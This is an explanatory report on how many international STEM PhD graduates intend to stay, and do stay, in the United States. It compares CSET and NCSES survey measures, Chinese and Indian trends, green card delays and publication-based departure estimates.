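# How many international STEM PhD graduates intend to stay in the United States

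## What the survey asks and what CSET found in 2020

Universities in the United States award about 58,000 research doctorates a year, about a third of them to people on temporary visas. The share is 61 percent in computer science and 54 percent in engineering, according to *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, the annual report of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). In the late 2010s, many people in Washington feared that the country was becoming less able to keep these graduates, especially those from China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, tested this against survey data in *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020). CSET calculated the share of international graduates in science, technology, engineering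 and mathematics (STEM) from 2000 to 2017 who intended to stay. It found "little evidence of decreasing U.S. attractiveness", as the share had held steady or risen slightly in all seven STEM fields it examined.

CSET's 2020 brief uses the Survey of Earned Doctorates (SED) to measure what graduates say they will do. In April 2022, CSET published a second brief, by Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, which uses the Survey of Doctorate Recipients to measure where graduates were living years later. Neither brief has a separate category for artificial intelligence; the closest is computer science.

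Staying takes a series of permits. Most foreign doctoral students hold an F-1 student visa. After the degree, Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets them work on that visa for a limited time, up to three years for a 2017 STEM graduate. Next, an employer usually applies for an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. Congress caps the number of H-1Bs each year, though universities are exempt. An employer can then sponsor the worker for a green card, which gives permanent residence. No country's nationals may receive more than 7 percent of the green cards subject to this limit in a year, so Indian and Chinese applicants wait longest. The SED question covers only the first year after graduation, when OPT normally applies, and the harder stages come later. OPT now looks less secure than it did when the graduates in CSET's data answered the survey. The Trump administration has proposed charging colleges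 as much as $100,000 for their students to take part (Alonso, *What OPT Is and How It Affects the Economy in 6 Charts*, 2026). Preliminary figures show the number of people on OPT falling for the first time in five years (Alonso, *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026*, 2026).

### The survey

The SED has run every year since 1958. NCSES, part of the National Science Foundation, runs it as a census and tries to reach everyone who earns a research doctorate at an accredited US university in the twelve months to 30 June. University coordinators give students the link when they apply to graduate. A contractor then follows up with people who have not replied, by e-mail, post, text message and finally telephone. Of the 58,131 people who earned a doctorate in 2024, 91.5 percent completed the survey, and NCSES's *Survey response rates* reports rates between 90.3 and 93.1 percent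 for every year since 2000. Half of the people who did not reply in 2024 came from just 20 universities, so the gaps are not random. Data on the 2025 graduates are also out, and The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Vast Racial Differences in the Financing of Doctoral Education* (2026) uses them to examine student debt.

CSET's rates are based on the question "Where do you intend to live in the year after graduation?" On average, about 92 percent of graduates answered it between 2009 and 2018. When graduates skipped it but gave a future employer's location, Zwetsloot and colleagues used that location. Most people fill in the survey in their last semester or soon after, so many already know where they are going. The question does not ask how long they intend to stay there, so someone with a one-year research post in Boston and a firm plan to go home afterwards counts the same as someone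 who hopes to become a citizen.

### Results by field and nationality

Computer science had the highest intention-to-stay rate in 2017, at 87 percent, followed by biology (86), engineering (85), the physical sciences (81), mathematics (79), the health sciences (73) and agriculture (69). The brief's summary rounds agriculture's figure up and lists every field at 70 percent or higher. Engineering has the most influence on any total because it produced about 5,400 international graduates a year in 2015–17, compared with 1,300 in computer science.

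Intention to stay varies more by nationality than by field. From 2012 to 2017, 95 percent of STEM PhD graduates from Iran intended to stay, as did 91 percent of those from India and 87 percent of those from China. The rate was 84 percent for Taiwan, 76 percent for Canada, 75 percent for both the European Union and South Korea, and 74 percent for Turkey. China was the only large source country where the rate had fallen markedly since the early 2000s. Among Indian graduates, the rate was above 90 percent in computer science, engineering, biology and the health sciences, and generally lowest in mathematics.

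Zwetsloot and colleagues note that students from richer places, such as Canada and the European Union, are less likely to stay. The pattern is loose, since Taiwan is rich but has a high rate, and Turkey is poorer than most of the European Union but has a slightly lower rate. The range is much wider when more countries are included. In NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas*, the rates for science and engineering graduates of 2020–23 run from 93.7 percent for Nepal to 14.1 percent for Saudi Arabia. With differences that large, a change in the mix of countries can move the overall rate even if graduates from each country are as keen to stay as before.

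The brief is open about several weaknesses:

- An intention on a form may not come true, and some people change their plans between filling it in and graduating. The authors answer that intentions correlate strongly with later residence across nationalities, and they suggest using the Survey of Doctorate Recipients to check, which is what CSET did in 2022.
- The SED covers only doctorates. The authors knew of no organization that collected comparable data on master's or bachelor's graduates.
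- Splitting the data by field and nationality at once leaves some very small groups. Early data for 2018 had the rate for Indian mathematicians dropping nine points, from 83 to 74 percent. Only about 55 Indians a year were earning mathematics doctorates, so nine points is about five people, and the early data covered only half of that year's eventual respondents.
- The brief describes and does not explain. Nothing in it separates a graduate who loves the country from one who had no offer at home.

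### Why the newer official figures look lower

CSET's figures stop at 2017. For 2020–23 graduates, NCSES reports rates of 81.1 percent in computer science, 80.3 percent in engineering and 73.9 percent in mathematics. NCSES calculates its rates differently from CSET, so these lower figures may not reflect a decline. Its figures for 2016–19, a period that includes CSET's last year, show how much the difference in method affects the rates.

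| Field | CSET, 2017 | NCSES, 2016–19 | NCSES, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 87% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
| Biology | 86% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Engineering | 85% | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| Physical sciences | 81% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Mathematics | 79% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Health sciences | 73% | 66.4% | 66.6% |
| Agriculture | 69% | 62.7% | 69.5% |

CSET's figures are higher than NCSES's in every field, by 3.4 to 6.6 points, for roughly the same graduates. In NCSES's series, computer science fell about one point, from 82.2 percent to 81.1 percent for 2020–23. Comparing that last figure with CSET's 87 percent would make the fall look like six points. Agriculture rose by almost seven points in NCSES's series and most other fields barely changed, though NCSES changed its field codes in 2021, which may have shifted some people between fields.

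The NCSES method differs in two known ways. It keeps graduates who gave no destination in the denominator, which counts them as not staying. It also covers only temporary visa holders, who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents when they graduate.

CSET's method is less certain because the brief doesn't define "international" or state its denominator. For nationality, CSET used an SED question for all non-citizens, which would include permanent residents, who already hold a green card and presumably stay more often. CSET counted about 13,900 international STEM graduates a year for 2015–17. In the same fields, NCSES counted about 11,900 temporary visa holders a year for 2012–15 and 13,100 for 2016–19, so CSET's group probably includes more than temporary visa holders.

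Zwetsloot and colleagues seem to have excluded people who did not answer from the denominator, since they describe their rates as measured by "respondents' answers" and give the response rate separately. Their rate of 96 to 97 percent for domestic graduates is weak evidence of the same thing. Counting every blank as a departure should lower that rate, but the 2024 counts in NCSES's annual report, minus the temporary visa holders who intended to stay, imply that about 95 percent of citizens and permanent residents in all fields gave a US destination even with the blanks included.

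A rough estimate suggests that these two differences could account for most of the gap. NCSES's *Survey item response rates* shows that in 2024 the agency knew the citizenship of 95.4 percent of graduates and the destination of 92.1 percent. So perhaps 3.5 percent of those with a known citizenship gave no destination, and dropping them would raise a rate of 80 percent to about 83 percent. If permanent residents make up a tenth of CSET's group and nearly all of them stay, including them adds about one more percentage point.

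NCSES's 2020–23 rate for all of science and engineering is 76.3 percent, but it includes psychology and the social sciences, which CSET leaves out. Only 57.1 percent of social scientists intended to stay. Without those two fields, the NCSES rate is about 79 percent.

### One class of graduates, three rates

NCSES publishes three different percentages for staying, all from the same survey forms. The class of 2024, in all fields including the humanities, shows how much they can differ. It had 19,371 temporary visa holders, of whom 75.8 percent intended to live in the United States, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. That is about 14,680 people. NCSES's *Temporary visa holder research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* counts 13,099 of these graduates who already had a job or a postdoctoral post (a temporary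 research position after the doctorate): 10,830 in the United States, 2,248 abroad, and 21 in a location NCSES did not know.

| Rate | Graduates staying | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-stay rate | about 14,680 who intend to live in the US | all 19,371 temporary visa holders | 75.8% |
| Definite-commitment share | 10,830 with a US post | all 19,371 temporary visa holders | 55.9% |
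| Expected stay rate | 10,830 with a US post | the 13,099 with a definite post anywhere | 82.7% |

The intention-to-stay rate is the share of these graduates who mean to be in the country next year, which is what most people want to know. It includes roughly 3,850 people who intended to stay but had no definite position yet. Some will have found one a month later, and others will have had to leave.

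The definite-commitment share measures how many graduates had secured a place by the time they filled in the form. It depends on employers as well as graduates, and it can change much more than intentions do. In science and engineering, it rose from 44.6 percent in 2012–15 to 56.8 percent in 2020–23, while the intention-to-stay rate rose from 73.4 to 76.3 percent. Part of the rise in the definite-commitment share may be due to NCSES changing its question about graduates' plans in 2017. A definite post may also be temporary, since 5,011 of the 10,830 US posts in 2024 were postdoctoral.

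The expected stay rate covers only foreign graduates who have a post and measures the share whose post is in the United States. It is the highest of the rates because it leaves out everyone still looking, and it would stay high even in a year when very few foreign graduates found work, as long as most of the posts they found were American. For computer science in 2024 it was 90 percent, though only 64 percent of the field's temporary visa holders had a US post.

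The NCSES glossary defines the expected stay rate as a share of "all temporary visa holders", but the same report calculates its 2024 rate for science and engineering only among those with posts. It divides the 9,681 people with US posts by the 11,438 with posts anywhere, which gives 85 percent. Dividing by all 16,738 temporary visa holders in those fields would give 58 percent.

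## How stay intentions have changed since 2000, above all among Chinese graduates

China sends more doctoral students to the United States than any other country, and its graduates have become less likely to say they will stay. Zwetsloot and colleagues put the share of Chinese STEM graduates who intended to stay at 95 percent in 2000–05 and 87 percent in 2012–17. But the number of Chinese graduates grew so quickly that more of them intended to stay at the end of the period than at the start. The first two rows of the table are from CSET, and the other two are derived from them.

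| Chinese STEM PhD graduates | 2000–05 | 2006–11 | 2012–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates per year | 2,740 | 3,788 | 4,646 |
| Intention-to-stay rate | 95% | 91% | 87% |
| Intending to stay, per year | about 2,600 | about 3,450 | about 4,040 |
| Others, per year | about 140 | about 340 | about 600 |

Most of the decline came before 2010, although these six-year averages make it look steady. CSET's two-year figures start close to 100 percent in many fields in 2000 and drop to between 85 and 90 percent by 2010. After that, the figures for most fields barely changed. Computer science rose slightly, to nearly 95 percent in 2016–17, and agriculture slipped to about 75 percent.

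For this reason, Zwetsloot and colleagues rejected the idea of a "reverse brain drain" of Chinese scientists leaving the United States. They were right that the rate had stopped falling. But the number of new Chinese PhDs planning to live elsewhere more than quadrupled (last row of the table), which may help explain why so many people believed in the drain. Chinese universities had far more potential recruits in 2015 than in 2002, even though nearly nine in ten graduates intended to stay in the United States.

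The share of all international graduates who intended to stay rose from about 80 percent in 2000–05 to 82 percent in 2012–17, even though the rate among Chinese graduates fell. These figures weight CSET's rate for each country by its number of graduates. The rise came from a change in the mix of countries, without which the overall rate would have stayed at about 80 percent. The number of Indian graduates rose from 838 to 2,030 a year and the number of Iranians from 82 to 657, and more than 90 percent of both groups intended to stay.

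### The official figures since 2012

In CSET's partial data for 2018, Chinese graduates' rates were down four points in computer science, mathematics and agriculture, and unchanged or up one point in the other four fields. NCSES has complete data for 2018 and later. Its rates run lower than CSET's, so its 82.7 percent for Chinese graduates in 2012–15 is not a drop from CSET's 87 percent. The science and engineering rates below come from NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas to stay* (2026).

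| Temporary visa holders | 2012–15 | 2016–19 | 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: intend to stay | 82.7% | 81.8% | 78.7% |
| India: intend to stay | 86.0% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| All countries: intend to stay | 73.4% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| China: have a US post | 49.4% | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| India: have a US post | 51.1% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| All countries: have a US post | 44.6% | 49.5% | 56.8% |

The Chinese rate fell by four points while the Indian rate rose by more than two. Of the 15 countries that NCSES lists by name, only China and Saudi Arabia had a lower rate in 2020–23 than in 2012–15. Brazil's rate rose from 49.3 to 71.2 percent and Mexico's from 58.2 to 76.0 percent. The number of Chinese graduates intending to stay still grew, from about 3,700 a year to 4,450 and then 4,600.

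NCSES's yearly rates for graduates in all fields show a sharp dip and a recovery that the 2020–23 average hides. The last column is calculated from NCSES's counts.

| Class | China | India | All temporary visa holders | All except China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 79.4% | 87.1% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| 2019 | 79.2% | 85.9% | 71.2% | 67.0% |
| 2020 | 80.1% | 88.0% | 73.0% | 69.3% |
| 2021 | 73.8% | 85.8% | 70.8% | 69.2% |
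| 2022 | 76.7% | 88.2% | 74.3% | 73.1% |
| 2023 | 77.6% | 89.0% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| 2024 | 79.3% | 88.4% | 75.8% | 73.9% |

By 2024, the share of Chinese graduates who intended to stay had returned to its 2018 and 2019 level. The share among other foreign graduates had risen in the meantime, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about eleven percentage points to five.

The share of Chinese graduates with definite commitments to stay in the United States rose from 49.4 to 60.1 percent over the three periods. A 2017 change to the survey question may explain part of this increase. But three of the four graduating classes in 2016–19 answered the new version, so the change probably explains little of the six-point rise from 2016–19 to 2020–23. The share among Indian graduates rose even faster.

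The decline was among Chinese graduates who intended to stay but had no definite US post. This group fell from about 33 percent of all Chinese graduates in 2012–15 to 19 percent in 2020–23. Graduates with a contract are less likely to have to change plans than those still looking, so the 2020–23 intention rate, though lower, probably better predicts where people will be a year later. The job market has since weakened. According to NCSES, the share of graduates of all nationalities with a definite post fell in every science and engineering field between 2023 and 2024, by as much as six percentage points in mathematics and the physical sciences.

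### Possible explanations

There are two falls to explain: the gradual one between 2000 and 2010, and the sudden one in 2021.

Between 2000–05 and 2012–17, no other country's rate in CSET's data fell by more than two points, and several rose. If the United States had lost its appeal to foreign scientists in general, those rates should have fallen too, so the earlier fall among Chinese graduates probably has to do with China or its students.

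Growing prosperity at home could explain why a smaller share of Chinese graduates now intend to stay. Grogger and Hanson (2011) found that foreign students from countries with higher average incomes are less likely to remain in the United States, and they expect more students to return as a country develops. China fits that pattern well, but the share of Taiwanese graduates intending to stay rose from 72 to 84 percent between 2000–05 and 2012–17. India also grew much richer in those years, and its share fell by only two percentage points.

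The graduates may also have changed. China's numbers rose from about 2,700 graduates a year to 4,600, and the larger group may include more people who always planned to go home. If the original 2,740 had kept their 95 percent rate, the 1,900 extra graduates would have needed a rate of about 75 percent to produce the later average, a plausible figure since it matches the European Union's rate. But growth in numbers does not lower the rate by itself. Iran's graduates increased eightfold with no fall in their rate, and China's numbers kept rising after 2010 while its rate did not change. A shift towards fields with low stay rates is not the main cause either, because the early decline happened within fields. Students' family wealth or sources of funding may have changed, but the national rates are not broken down by either.

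A rise in blank answers, which NCSES counts as not staying, probably explains less than one point of the four-point fall in the Chinese rate. NCSES's *Item response rates* and its later figures imply that about 9 percent of all graduates had no known destination in 2012–15 and about 8 percent in 2020–23. Many of these people gave no citizenship either, so the rate for temporary visa holders excludes them. Among graduates whose citizenship NCSES knew, the share without a known destination rose from roughly 2.5 percent to 3.2 percent between the two periods.

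Blank answers are an even less likely cause of the 2021 dip, since by the same calculation they became slightly rarer that year. These response figures cover all nationalities, so Chinese graduates could have differed, but about 11 percent of them would have had to skip the question to produce the whole drop. The survey's overall response rate was steady before 2010, so it gives no sign of a problem in those years.

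The 2021 dip coincided with the pandemic, as that class graduated between July 2020 and June 2021. The Chinese rate fell by 6.3 points from the year before. The Indian rate also fell, by 2.2 points, and the Turkish rate by seven, but the rate for the Americas rose by four. The rate for all non-Chinese graduates together barely changed, from 69.3 percent in 2020 to 69.2 percent in 2021. So if the pandemic caused the dip, it must have affected Chinese graduates differently from other graduates. Chinese graduates also had a political reason to reconsider staying.

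### Fear among established Chinese scientists

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. The best-known was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later, and the government retired the initiative's name in early 2022.

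Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 percent of all respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

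No national list of such researchers exists, so the survey used a convenience sample of people it happened to reach who chose to answer. According to the paper, the survey probably exaggerates the initiative's effect, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. Having thought about leaving is also much weaker than intending to live abroad next year.

Xie and colleagues measured departures by tracking the institutional addresses on more than 2.3 million scientific papers. By 2018, the number of early-career scientists returning to China each year was already four to five times its 2005–10 level, and the number of experienced scientists was three to four times its level then. The increase sped up in most fields after the initiative began, and by 2021 returns outside the life sciences had reached five to six times their 2005–10 level. Much of the growth therefore came before the initiative.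 The index is also based on the number of people leaving, so it would rise with the number of Chinese scientists in America even if each were no more likely to leave. Xie and colleagues say that returnees are a very small part of the Chinese-American scientific workforce.

Unlike most new graduates, many professors have citizenship or a green card and no longer depend on an employer to sponsor them. They also sign the grant applications and disclosure forms that the investigations focused on, and Chinese universities can offer them money and prestige that few new PhDs could expect. Someone who stayed for 15 years and then left for Beijing still counts in the SED as a graduate who intended to stay, so senior scientists could leave in growing numbers without any change in the share of new graduates who intend to stay.

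Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the initiative discouraged new Chinese PhDs from working in the United States. They did not survey any such graduates, although junior faculty in their sample were more likely than senior faculty to consider leaving. In the SED, the share of Chinese graduates intending to stay held at 79 to 80 percent for the classes of 2019 and 2020, during the initiative. It fell for the class of 2021, which graduated during both the pandemic and the Gang Chen case, and the effects of the two cannot be separated using national rates alone.

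### Intentions since the 2024 survey

The class of 2024 had graduated by June of that year, seven months before Donald Trump returned to office. The 2025 figures from The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education cover debt, not plans to stay. Even the 2025 stay rates would only partly show the effect of the new policies, because that class graduated between July 2024 and June 2025, and many of its members will have answered the survey before the policies began.

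A survey of biomedical laboratories gives an earlier indication. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur were already studying the management of 2,466 such laboratories when the new administration began to freeze grants and revoke student visas (*Before the Exodus?*, 2026). Sadun recalls that the postdocs they were interviewing started to talk about these actions (Powell, *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, 2026). In March 2025 the team wrote to the laboratories' 13,240 doctoral students and postdocs to ask how likely they were to stay in the United States, and how likely they had been six months earlier.

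Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* describes a survey that received 916 complete responses. The share likely or very likely to stay was 72 percent, down from 93 percent based on respondents' recall of their earlier intentions. The drop was larger among foreign trainees than among Americans, and it was largest among Europeans, followed by Indians and Latin Americans.

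The researchers chose the laboratories before the policies existed, so they did not pick people for their grievances. Respondents and nonrespondents were at similar career stages, and similar shares had a foreign undergraduate degree (39 and 38 percent). But only 8.3 percent of those surveyed replied, and worried people had more reason to do so. In the extreme case where no nonrespondent had changed their mind, the fall across all the laboratories would be less than two percentage points.

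The 93 percent baseline depends on memory, and people who are angry now may remember the past as better than it was. Azoulay and colleagues could check this for 262 respondents who had said in telephone interviews before the end of 2024 how satisfied they were with their PhD. Agarwal reports that this check verified the recalled answers. It did not cover the question about staying, so the size of the drop in intentions to stay is less certain.

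The survey indicates that within weeks of the first measures, many young biomedical scientists felt less sure of staying, especially foreign ones. They were reacting partly to plans that the government had announced but not yet carried out. Subtracting 21 points from the Chinese rate of 79.3 percent would be a mistake, because about 60 percent of the sample had an American undergraduate degree, many respondents were years from graduating, and the question set no time limit on staying. Chinese trainees were also not among the groups that Agarwal names as having the largest declines.

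## Whether graduates do stay

Two years after its brief on intentions, CSET published *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), which examined where graduates were living. It used the 2017 Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR), which was sent to 124,580 people, about 11 percent of those with a US research doctorate in science, engineering or health. Of roughly 178,000 international STEM PhDs who graduated between 2000 and 2015, 77 percent were living in the United States in February 2017. The rate was 90 percent for Chinese graduates, 87 percent for Indian graduates and 66 percent for everyone else.

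Few of the graduates who left were Chinese, although U.S. policymakers worried mostly about China. By the brief's counts, about 41,800 of these graduates were living abroad. Some 5,300 of them were Chinese and 3,700 Indian, so more than three quarters came from other countries. Stay rates varied much less by field than by nationality, ranging from 74 percent in the physical sciences to 79 percent in engineering.

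The 77 percent figure covers sixteen graduating classes on a single date. By then, the class of 2000 had had about 17 years to leave and the class of 2015 less than two, so the figure does not give the chance of staying for any particular length of time. The share who stay also does not fall steadily with time since graduation, since 79 percent of the class of 2000 was still in the country but only 65 percent of the class of 2003.

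Corrigan and colleagues suggest that Chinese and Indian graduates who leave mostly do so right after the degree, while those from other countries leave gradually. Among the other nationalities, the stay rate is lower for older classes, at 54 percent for 2002–03 compared with 76 percent for 2014–15. But the same pattern would appear if later classes were more eager to stay, and CSET's 2020 brief shows that intentions to stay rose among graduates from several countries over that period.

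CSET started with the 2019 SDR but set it aside because the National Science Foundation had warned that graduates living abroad were less likely to respond that year, which could bias the stay rates, especially for individual countries. The 2019 data also gave an overall stay rate of 77 percent, but CSET did not feel able to conclude that the rate had not changed. NCSES's *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* (2026) leaves a gap for 2019 in its own series.

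This survey has long had trouble reaching people abroad. Before 2003, it dropped anyone who had been out of the country for two rounds in a row, according to NORC (2019), a research organization at the University of Chicago. It has fully covered graduates of every class, wherever they live, only since 2015.

### The 2023 figures

NCSES now publishes a short-term stay rate, measured about five years after graduation, and a long-term rate, measured after about ten. Both cover people who held temporary visas when they graduated. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) reports that 73 percent of those who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19 (32,650 of 44,450) were living in the United States in February 2023. NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) reports a long-term rate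 of 68 percent for the graduates of 2012–14.

Chinese graduates had a five-year stay rate of 83 percent and a ten-year rate of 85 percent. For Indian graduates, the rates were 86 and 75 percent. The five-year and ten-year rates describe different graduating classes, so the higher ten-year rate for Chinese graduates does not mean that some of them left and came back.

The totals include social scientists, of whom only 49 percent stayed. Without them, the overall rates would be about 77 percent after five years and 71 percent after ten. CSET's rates are still not quite comparable, because its 2022 brief, like the 2020 one, probably includes permanent residents. CSET counted about 14,200 international STEM graduates a year for 2012–14, while NCSES's figures without the social sciences include about 12,400 temporary visa holders a year.

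The 2023 survey went to 125,262 people and 65 percent responded, according to NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients*. That is enough for a solid national total, but the rates for smaller groups vary widely between rounds. In the 2021 round, published in NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024), the five-year stay rate was 88 percent for China and 79 percent for India. In the 2023 round, India's rate was higher than China's. The ten-year rate for computer and mathematical scientists rose from 63 to 76 percent between the same two rounds, even though the two groups shared a graduating class. A change of a few points in one country or field is therefore not enough to show a trend.

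### Do intentions predict residence?

Zwetsloot and colleagues defended their use of intentions by citing a strong correlation with later residence. Grogger and Hanson called the intention to stay a "noisy signal" of where people end up. The NCSES figures support both descriptions. In the table, the intention rates come from the SED and the residence rates from the 2023 SDR.

| Temporary visa holders | Intended to stay, 2016–19 graduates | In the US after about 5 years, 2017–19 graduates | Intended to stay, 2012–15 graduates | In the US after about 10 years, 2012–14 graduates |
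|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 75.0% | 73% | 73.4% | 68% |
| Iran | 92.3% | 97% | 88.8% | 96% |
| India | 87.8% | 86% | 86.0% | 75% |
| China | 81.8% | 83% | 82.7% | 85% |
| Taiwan | 79.6% | 68% | 72.7% | 66% |
| South Korea | 67.5% | 50% | 63.7% | 45% |
| Canada | 65.3% | 59% | 60.5% | 62% |
| Turkey | 64.7% | 53% | 63.4% | 50% |

Ranking the seven countries by intention rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by five-year stay rate, and the correlation between the two rates is about 0.96. But a correlation can be that high even when the rates themselves differ. For China and India, which supply almost half of these graduates, the intention rate was within two percentage points of the stay rate. For Iran it was lower than the stay rate, so some Iranians who had planned to go elsewhere, or had left the question blank, must have stayed. The intention rate was higher than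 the stay rate by about 12 points for Taiwan and Turkey, and by more than 17 for South Korea.

According to CSET's 2020 brief, 95 percent of the Chinese graduates of 2000–05 intended to stay in the United States. CSET's 2022 brief reports that about 94 percent of the same classes were living there in 2017, at least eleven years after they graduated.

Intention rates are also close to stay rates within individual fields. With the SED fields grouped to match the SDR's, the two rates are within two percentage points of each other after five years in engineering, the life sciences and the physical sciences. In computing and mathematics, about 79 percent intended to stay and 75 percent did.

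The SED asks only about the first year, so these gaps do not mean that graduates answered wrongly. The gaps matter when someone uses the answers to forecast where graduates will live in five years, and for South Korea that forecast is far off.

The comparison has some technical flaws, and most of them turn out to be small:

- The class of 2016 is in the intention figures but not in the five-year residence figures. It makes up about a quarter of its group, so even if its intention rate was four points away from that of the other classes, it would shift the average by only one point.
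- Leaving blank answers out of NCSES's intention rate would raise it from 75 to about 77 percent overall. Intentions would then overstate residence by four points instead of two.
- The country samples are small. The SDR samples about one graduate in ten, so the Turkish rate probably comes from fewer than 100 replies and chance alone could move it by ten points. The Korean gap is too wide for that, and the 2021 round also had a low Korean rate, at 57 percent.

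The two surveys are also not fully independent. NCSES weights the SDR replies to match all graduates on several characteristics, including location after graduation. This helps correct for people who planned to leave, left, and do not answer the survey, but not for those who planned to stay and later left without replying. If there are many people in the second group, intentions are less reliable than the table suggests.

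### The wait for a green card

The per-country cap on green cards has created long queues for Indian and Chinese applicants. Corrigan and colleagues cite a projection that a Chinese national applying in 2020 in the usual categories for graduates would wait more than a decade, and an Indian national more than 80 years. In April 2021, over 380,000 Indians with approved applications were waiting for an employment-based green card.

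The queue keeps people on temporary status, but it does not by itself force anyone to leave. An H-1B visa normally lasts three years and can run for three more, and a holder with a pending green card application can keep renewing it after that. In February 2017, about 12 percent of Indians who earned STEM PhDs in 2004–07 were still temporary residents, compared with 5 percent of their Chinese counterparts.

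Some graduates give up waiting for permanent residency and leave. MacGarvie and Kahn (2020), in *The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs*, found that the stay rate of Chinese graduates fell by 2.1 percentage points for each year of delay. The stay rate was 10.6 points lower among Indian graduates facing a delay of at least five and a half years. For Chinese graduates, a three-year delay is therefore associated with about six fewer in every hundred staying.

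These are associations, and other things were changing besides the queues. MacGarvie and Kahn also found that the growth of science in the home country had an important influence on stay rates. National income mattered only through its effect on science funding, which is a more specific version of the link Grogger and Hanson found between a country's income and its graduates' return. On this account, a richer country that did not spend more on research would attract few of them back.

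The 2023 figures fit the idea that waiting matters for Indians. Among graduates of the early 2010s, the Indian ten-year stay rate is 11 points below the intention rate, while the Chinese rate is slightly above it. The Indian ten-year rate was also low in the 2021 round, at 77 percent. But the cap cannot be the main reason foreign graduates in general leave, because South Koreans and Turks do not face the Indian queue and leave at much higher rates.

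### Tracing graduates through their papers

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on survey responses, and it gives a less encouraging picture of the later years. It covers about 800,000 STEM dissertations completed at US universities between 1980 and 2019. A machine-learning model, trained on the records of researchers who had registered their own publications, matched each graduate to later scientific papers, and the addresses on those papers show where the graduate worked. In the study's main method, a graduate counts as having emigrated if foreign addresses outnumber American ones for two years in a row.

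The researchers checked their method against employment histories that some graduates had posted online. About 85 percent of the moves it detected were real, and it detected about 80 percent of the real moves. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, so bad matching is unlikely to have inflated the main result by much.

About 10 percent of all the graduates, including Americans, left the United States within five years, 20 percent within ten and 25 percent within 15. Among the graduates of 2000–09, roughly 30 percent of those in engineering, mathematics and computer science left within 15 years, compared with less than 20 percent in biology. China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s.

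Shvadron and colleagues describe their rates as consistent with the surveys, which is true at five years. Their five-year rate is about a quarter of the foreign share of graduates, so if every leaver were foreign, about a quarter of foreign graduates would have left, close to the SDR's five-year figure of 27 percent.

At 15 years the figures no longer agree. The departure rate then equals about half of the foreign share, though this may be low, since dividing 25 percent by the 40 to 45 percent foreign share of recent decades gives closer to 60 percent. In CSET's snapshot, only 27 percent of the international graduates of 2000–03 were living abroad 13 to 17 years later.

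Americans who emigrate account for part of the gap, but probably a small part. If 5 percent of US citizens were abroad, they would account for about three of the 25 points.

The restriction to active scientists, defined as graduates with at least five matched papers, probably matters more. A chemist who joins an American company and stops publishing drops out of the data, while one who goes home to a professorship remains. Many future professors also do postdoctoral work in the United States first, which could explain why the two sources agree at five years and diverge later. Raising the threshold to ten papers increased the estimated departure rates, which the researchers attribute partly to false matches, since these are more likely for people with many papers.

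The SDR may miss people who have left. Suppose that 70 percent of graduates in the United States replied, compared with 50 percent of those abroad, and that the weighting corrected none of the difference. A true departure rate of 40 percent would then appear as 32 percent, the SDR's ten-year figure. These response rates are hypothetical, but they are not extreme for a survey in which a third of people do not reply. The ten-year stay rate of 68 percent is therefore probably somewhat too high. The estimate that half have left after 15 years probably overstates departures among PhDs as a whole, though perhaps not among those who make a career of research.

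The United States still benefits from the work of graduates who leave. US patent holders make about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to the papers they write before leaving, and about 50 percent of the citations to papers they write afterwards. The destination country's share rises from 2 to 10 percent.

### The physics PhDs of 2025

These stay rates all describe people who graduated before 2020. The first evidence on departures after the policy changes of 2025 comes from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), which contacts new physics PhDs the winter after they graduate. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29 percent of non-citizens who graduated in 2024–25 had left the country by the following winter, up from 16 percent the year before. This was the largest one-year rise in AIP's data, which begin in 1996–97, and the departure rate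 for all physics PhDs was the highest in 30 years.

Of the foreign physical scientists who graduated in 2017–19, 25 percent had left the United States after about five years. A larger share of the foreign physicists who graduated in 2025 left within months.

According to AIP, US institutions awarded 2,067 physics PhDs that year, 45 percent of them to non-citizens, so the 13-point rise amounts to only about 120 people. When a graduate does not reply, AIP asks the adviser, which should help it find more of the people who have moved abroad than an ordinary survey would.

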